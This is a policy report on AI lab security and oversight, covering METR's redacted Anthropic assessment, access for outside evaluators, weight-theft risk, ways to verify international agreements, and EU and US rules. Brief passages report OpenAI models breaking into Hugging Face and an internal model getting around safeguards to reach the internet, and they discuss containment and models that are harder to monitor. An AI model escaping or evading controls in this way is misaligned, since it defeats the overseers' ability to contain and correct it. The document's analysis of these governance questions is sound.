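General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut off the money, or put the project's leaders through burdensome investigations after the war. When Congress later held hearings on atomic spying, Groves argued that the project's security had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. Someone watching for careless talk could easily miss a deliberate spy such as Klaus Fuchs.

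Concern about Congress also played a part in the release of the Smyth Report, the official account that Soviet engineers later used as a checklist. Officials wanted to make clear what people could discuss. Groves feared that uncontrolled disclosures by journalists and former employees might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that hiding the Manhattan Project from politicians may have drawn effort away from stopping Soviet espionage. We don't know how many spies Groves would have caught with different priorities, since the project had other weaknesses too. A lab's security team could make the same mistake by using its staff and monitoring tools to look for employees who talk to regulators rather than for foreign agents.

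Wellerstein also warns that secrecy rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. In the early Cold War, the US built a large stock of thermonuclear weapons without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using them, possibly in part because of secrecy.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic invited outsiders in but limited what they could publish. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

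The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see. The material included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficient the company's training methods had become
- the computing power it used for different purposes
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- internal surveys and analyses of how much AI was helping.

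METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of agreed topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data it considered too sensitive. METR then gave the company a full report of about 100 pages.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing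 what they covered.

METR could still publish its main estimate, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence includes an index of test scores that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

Readers got much less help in judging what would happen next. METR said it had seen no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but that it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the evidence behind one of the most important findings.

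Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. A spy would have wanted much of the redacted material, which covered which methods had worked and who was behind them, and publishing it could have helped rivals as much as a theft would. Chan and Huamani report that McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would worsen the risks METR was worried about. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed for safety and how many only protected the business.

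METR's access also let it check what Anthropic had told the public. The company's August risk report called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

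In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic could have published its doubts in August with little risk to security, because a rival would have learned nothing from them about how to build a better model.

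Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, and a lab would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Outside scientists would also have less to gain from moving quickly than a lab's staff would. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She wants readers to have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying, but readers of METR's November assessment also have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

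### Hidden power and the case for open weights

Stronger security could also let a few people use a powerful system without anyone else knowing. The measures for SL5 best suit models a lab keeps for its own use, which customers, journalists and most researchers never see. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration was clear only when the internal models were included.

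Company leaders or officials might use a frontier model to gain political power or to break into other people's computers. Compartments, which limit each employee to one part of a project, would make this easier to hide because employees may not know what the whole project is for.

Security can also restrain the people in charge. If two people must approve any use of the weights and a log records it, an executive can't easily run a private copy. But the executive may choose who approves and who reads the log. These controls protect the public only if someone outside the company can check them.

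Advocates of open weights would solve the problem by publishing the weights. Researchers could then study the model without the company's permission, and there would be no secret file to steal. Anyone with enough chips could run the model, so no small group would have it to itself. Advocates also argue that if foreign states are going to steal the weights anyway, secrecy mainly keeps them from the public.

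American officials similarly defended releasing the Smyth Report by arguing that the Soviets would easily obtain most of its contents anyway. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the report's critics were "more right than wrong", because even a general outline of the American project could save the Soviets time. Publishing a model's weights would give away much more than an outline. It would also give the weights to every state and criminal group at once, whereas a state that had to steal them might need years and could then keep them to itself.

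Open weights also reveal less about a lab than they seem to. The file contains no record of how the company trained the model, what it does with unreleased models or how fast its research is moving. METR used interviews and training records that it couldn't have got from a downloaded copy of Claude. The people with the most chips could still do the most with the model.

Openness makes the most sense for models whose misuse would do limited harm, because outside study can then bring large benefits at little risk. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a mistake would do great harm and be impossible to undo.

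### Why oversight needs secure weights

A government can control only the copies of a model it knows about. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US order of June 2026, but a stolen copy would have kept working, with no limits on its use.

International agreements are harder still, because each state may suspect the others of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check whether others are keeping their promises, assuming that any cheater would have a government's resources.

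One possible promise is not to train models above a certain size. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check records of what the chips had been doing. A forbidden training run could not have taken place there if

N × t − V < R

where N is the number of chips, t is the number of hours in the period, V is the number of chip-hours the inspectors have verified, and R is the number a forbidden run would need. As an invented example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. A run that needed 5 million could not have been hidden among them.

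This method works much less well for a promise about how a finished model is used. A promise never to use a model without certain safeguards has to cover every copy. A secret copy that needed 16 chips would use only about 35,000 chip-hours in 90 days, which would easily fit among the unexplained ones. It could also run in a small building the inspectors didn't know about.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. The other side would first need to know where every copy of the weights was and check that none could leave before it could watch the machines that run the model. This is more practical with a few secure sites, since each additional site needs its own monitoring and gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

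Some equipment could help prevent both theft and cheating. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a training run spread over many sites. The slow connection would also delay anyone trying to send out the weights.

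But a foreign inspector may also be a spy. Inspectors could check a lab's records by rerunning some of the work, but this could expose the lab's methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they call that "a tall order". Confidential computing could let two states test a model with a program they had both approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. But existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a state from cheating.

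Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. It could check the chip's memory against the work the lab had declared, and its casing would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Physical inspections could often replace these methods, but a state worried about spies may refuse to let inspectors in.

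Even perfectly secure weights would not stop another country from training a similar model, so an agreement would still have to cover chips and training.

### Letting some outsiders in

Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its employees and compared the plan to this system, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. METR's study of acceleration began earlier, under separate terms.

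Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the highest tier.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The company says the assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI,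 agrees that they fall short.

The terms of four reviews, as described by METR, CNA, NDTV, thezvi and Mother Jones, differ considerably:

| Review in 2026 | What the outsiders can see | What the lab can remove | What the outsiders can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on site and with an escort | Sensitive information | A broad summary of a 61-page report, without disclosing the redactions |
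| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Its findings, and any objections to the redactions |
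| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; information from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Working on site with company laptops makes it harder for evaluators to take secrets away, by accident or on purpose. But access rules can also keep evaluators from learning facts that matter for safety. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor. METR might have to infer this from the model's behaviour, because Anthropic keeps architecture off limits. The lab also chooses its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

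Lack of time also limits outside evaluators, who can miss an important document even if they are allowed to read it. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its models breached Hugging Face had only six days on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Summaries let a lab report its conclusions without giving away its methods, but readers can't see what was left out. Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. METR later gained the right to dispute redactions, which should make misleading omissions riskier for Anthropic, but METR still can't reveal the missing information.

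Auditors with security clearances, working for a regulator or a legislature, could read an unredacted report in a secure room. thezvi has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full assessment. Members could then question the company about evidence kept secret from its competitors.

The public would still see only the auditors' verdict. A government that decides who gets clearance could exclude its critics or hide its own use of the model. Requiring citizenship would rule out many foreign-born experts. The office holding the unredacted reports would need strong security too, since a spy who got in could learn the secrets of several labs.

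Protected reporting channels could reveal things that neither a lab nor its auditors had looked for. Employees could give confidential information to a particular outside body without being punished, but the lab could still treat sending the same files anywhere else as a leak. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well, and could help check claims about models, development practices and chip production. METR wants labs to allow staff to be interviewed without a manager present.

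A reporting channel helps only if someone who knows about a problem is willing to report it. Compartments reduce the number of people who know enough to do so, and an employee with only part of the information may raise a false alarm. The body that receives the report therefore needs enough access to investigate it, including access to compartments the employee has never seen.

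## Why are labs less secure than their critics and staff want?

Evaluators and inspectors can rely on a lab's control over its models only if nobody has copied the models. Public evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to stop a capable state from copying theirs.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments put both companies at or slightly below SL3, a level not meant to stop attacks by states. The accounts of its story in Daily Sabah and ProtoThema do not identify who made the assessments, or whether the assessors tested the companies' systems or only read documents. The rating also doesn't show which measures are missing. A lab could restrict outgoing data very well and still fall short of SL3 because it can't detect insiders.

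Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security and told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3. No report attributes the ratings to her.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not good enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not think any leading developer had reached the level required. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report covers events only up to 15 July, so it leaves out later improvements. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) noted that Anthropic reviews records of how its staff use AI agents, but that these reviews did not yet cover every employee or all activity on sensitive computing clusters.

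The risk report also describes a small breach. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used it to access Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip.

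In reply to the *Financial Times* story, Anthropic called protecting the most advanced models from states a national security challenge. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report, the company also said it had delayed its next training run, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. OpenAI said its layers of protection included AI tools. Neither reply, as reported, disputed the rating.

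### What the labs have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, promising stronger protection for more dangerous models. Its scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) is separate from RAND's and covers both security and safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic has since made some of its promises more specific and loosened others. In October 2024 it said it would sweep its offices for hidden listening devices, two years before OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room. In March 2025 it specified which model abilities would require stronger security, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. These included the ability to help a state programme with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

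In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a full public definition of ASL-4, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But it had also promised to define the tests that would warn of a model approaching those thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

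Other labs' frameworks from 2025 differ in how much they promise and when:

- Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that had substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.
- OpenAI required stronger security for models with "High" capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It could relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards.
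- Meta promised to restrict models in its highest risk category to a small number of experts, and to protect them as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- xAI, now SpaceXAI, wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state.

Only Google DeepMind named a level designed to stop states, and it offered its levels as recommendations for the whole field, reasoning that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. OpenAI and Meta set their conditions for a similar reason, because both were reluctant to promise security that might leave them behind a less careful competitor. By Google DeepMind's scale, Anthropic should arguably be at SL3 already, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and believed that AI's help was much of the reason.

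### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees complained about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some were left thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

They complained mainly that too many people could see sensitive information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects that had nothing to do with their job. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said the company had not regularly checked for security flaws in its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed test environments) where researchers try out new models. Employees often modified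 these tools, and the changes were not always tested.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration had the title "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

OpenAI had tightened its security well before the events of 2026. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes "tenting", which OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2024. Staff working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared offices. OpenAI also moved much of its technology to computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked all internet connections it had not specifically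 approved.

These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could guard its weights and newest algorithms closely while leaving a large store of ordinary code open to most engineers. Hacktron's researchers found roughly this in July 2026. People who describe their employer's failings to a reporter are also more likely than their colleagues to be dissatisfied. But the five agreed on the shared repository, and OpenAI disputed only how much of its sensitive work was there.

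OpenAI seems to act fastest after a shock. It sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, and Hacktron broke into OpenAI. The next month, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one person familiar with the matter. Reuters did not say what prompted the transfer, so the link to the July break-ins is an inference from the dates. After Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced it was planning another security "sprint".

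### Why speed tends to win

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. A simple example shows how this can happen even if every lab would like to be more secure. Suppose strong security would save each of two labs $1 billion in expected losses from theft. It would also slow a lab down, and if only one lab slowed down, $3 billion of business would move to the other. One lab's gain or loss would then be:

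| | The other lab adopts strong security | The other lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| This lab adopts it | +$1 billion | −$2 billion |
| This lab does not | +$3 billion | 0 |

Each lab earns $2 billion more by not adopting strong security, whatever the other lab does. So neither adopts it and both gain nothing, although each would have gained $1 billion if both had adopted it. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever slowing down alone would lose a lab more in business than it would save by preventing thefts.

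Labs also see the effect of a late product in the next quarter's sales, but they may never discover a theft. The staff who would have to work under the restrictions may not want them either. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly, and Reuters reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract employees and encourage new ideas.

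Some weaknesses, though, are at least as likely to come from ordinary disorganisation as from competition. Removing old accounts that can still reach the weights, or checking a modified test environment before using it, takes engineers' time but hardly slows research afterwards. Labs may neglect such work because companies that double in size every year or so tend to build systems faster than they can secure them.

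Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve a lab's behaviour. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

This probably works less well for security than for published safety research. Candidates can't see most of a lab's defences, and the strictest ones, such as travel reporting and closed compartments, are more likely to put them off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects more broadly that a company that wants to lead on safety by leading on capability encourages its rivals to race on both.

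Blocking distillation may give labs a stronger reason to protect their weights. If a rival can no longer copy a model's skills by asking it questions, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. RogerDearnaley, commenting on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suspects that this has already increased political support for better security.

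### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and made security the top priority for several months, ahead of research where necessary. The company had decided that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

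About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

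The delay to its next model is a more direct test, because it slows the lab in the race with its competitors. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in the filing for its stock-market listing on 26 October. The company said it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by more than a month to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

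On 30 November Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He said another reason for the delay was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He also said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei announced or described several other steps in the same essay, only some of which protect against theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* give the details.

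| Step | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Highly restricted clusters for training and running the most sensitive models | Security |
| Moving more research into similar secure environments | Security, especially of algorithmic insights |
| Finding and fixing more than 18,000 flaws in internal systems | Security |
| Replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, written with Claude's help | Security |
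| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects | Security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
| Improving training data and environments | Alignment |
| Holding back the general release of new models until misuse filters improve | Preventing misuse by customers |
| Limiting employees' use of one frontier model during further tests | Control of the model |
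| Waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Slowing AI-driven research |

The pause in releases and the delay in training were separate decisions, although Johnson describes the announcement as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model. The 18,000 flaws are hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, other labs that have not searched as hard probably have thousands of flaws they don't know about.

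### Was the delay a real sacrifice?

A six-week delay is long by Amodei's account of the race. By his estimate, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic's competitors kept working at full speed, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American company.

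Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic gave up that much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that the company may have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, in which case it would have given up little by delaying.

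The filing is better evidence than the essay because a company that misleads investors in a filing risks legal action. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but accepts for this reason that Anthropic probably did move something. The article also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so customers saw no gap.

OpenAI had also slowed down, delaying the training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI was worried about controlling its models rather than about theft, but its delay made Anthropic's less risky, because a company loses less ground by waiting when its main competitor is waiting too.

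Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of slower training, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons and shareholders had known about the delay for a month.

So there is fair evidence that a lab will delay its work by some weeks for security when it is rich, close to the frontier and worried about its next model. That is more than one would expect from DePue's remark. It is weaker evidence that labs would accept permanent restrictions, because a lab can work as fast as before once a delay ends.

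### Could one lab afford SL4 alone?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest labs. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the share sale raised another $81 billion. If SL4 cost a hypothetical $5 billion a year, the first year would take less than 4% of the cash Anthropic had before the sale. But most of that cash will go on computing power, for which thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

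Lost speed is a bigger problem, because SL4 would slow the lab's work every year. A lab that worked 10% more slowly would lose about five weeks a year to an equally good competitor, so a three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years. At 20%, it would be gone in 15 months. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much SL4 would slow a lab. The slowdown might be small if AI agents did most of the research inside the secure network, since searches at the door and a ban on phones wouldn't slow them down.

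A lab could also apply SL4 only to its most valuable models, and Anthropic's restricted clusters are a step in that direction. Researchers could then work normally on older models. But the newest models are the ones researchers most want to use and labs most want to sell.

Even a lab that accepted these costs would do the public only limited good if a competitor had a similar model and weaker defences. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing from each. The chance that it gets at least one model is 51%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance is still about 34%, and it will be higher if the state redirects its effort to the weaker lab. If both labs cut their risk to 5%, the chance of losing at least one model falls to about 10%.

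Labs also can't buy all the security they need. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that they would need specialist help from the US government and access to its classified assessments of foreign threats. But Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the newspaper that the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

Amodei also wants legal requirements, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough because one careless company can endanger the public even if the others are careful. thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down much unless the rest of the industry does. On this evidence, one lab could probably keep a few unreleased models at SL4, but it is much less likely to put all its frontier work under those restrictions while its competitors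 remain at SL3.

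## What have governments done, and what more could they do?

If every lab had to meet the same security standard, no lab would lose business by being the only one to meet it. Most existing laws don't set such a standard. The EU lets each developer decide which attackers it will guard against, while California makes developers publish their security practices and follow them.

### The EU's code of practice

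The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how they can do so. Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act. The Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

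Each developer sets its own "Security Goal", which determines what counts as adequate security. The developer has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". For a frontier lab, that last group would presumably include foreign intelligence agencies, but the code doesn't specify how strong the protection against them has to be.

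It lists specific safeguards, including keeping a register of every copy of the weights, encrypting the weights, checking at least every six months which people and programs can reach them, and running background checks on staff who could get access. The list doesn't match any one of RAND's security levels, since tracking every copy belongs to SL2, while confidential computing and tests of employees' integrity belong to SL4. Developers can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and they need confidential computing only "as appropriate".

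Most measures designed for AI protect weights rather than the methods used to make them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

A developer must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and security by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains how the safeguards meet the Security Goal and how far they follow outside guidance such as RAND's. The developer can't redact anything unless a national security law requires it. The office therefore sees much more than the public, and it could itself become a target for espionage. The reports may describe new architectures that make training more efficient, so a spy inside the office could learn about several labs' methods.

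Signatories must also tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP, but labs can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe the practices they use to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum for those practices.

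California's law makes a lab's promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. This gives labs a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

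New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it is mainly about transparency, and its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules, so the requirements may become more specific.

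Illinois lawmakers have passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

### Federal law

The strictest federal requirement applies to military contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the Secretary of Defense to create a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system. The department must then require the companies that develop, store or run those systems to follow it. The highest tier must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government's computers for intelligence and military work.

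Section 1513 ties protection to an outside benchmark, unlike the EU and California rules. But it doesn't cover labs without military contracts, or unreleased models that the Pentagon hasn't acquired. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, it barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A lab shut out of military work would also be exempt from the security requirements, even if a foreign state wanted its models.

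Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It set a 180-day deadline for a progress update but no deadline for the requirements.

Labs outside the military supply chain get advice. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) orders the NSA to write voluntary guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The agency must identify which parts of a lab's work would help such a state most, and it can publish its findings in classified or unclassified form.

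The White House has taken a similar approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which labs can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the order rules out mandatory licensing. It also subjects government testing to rules on cybersecurity and insider risk, which matter because every new group with access gives spies another way in.

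Congress has considered broader laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a committee vote in late August, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would require outside audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. The override could suspend the rules in California and New York before anyone knows how well they work.

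### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

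At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would set up their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held their first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

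These audits may reveal little about a lab's defenses against spying. The controls are meant to detect dangerous abilities and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Containing a model helps protect its weights, but none of the four promises, as reported, sets a standard for protecting them from theft. An auditor could therefore approve a lab's controls without testing whether a foreign agency could get in.

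A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law.

### What senators asked the labs

In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, asking about Chinese employees and a range of other security issues. Banks's office published the full list of questions on 30 April. The senators asked whether each company believes it can protect its weights and other sensitive insights from Chinese attackers, and what it would need if not. They also asked whether it would tell the US government about a suspected theft, and what it would do if one of its own models tried to steal weights or send sensitive information to China.

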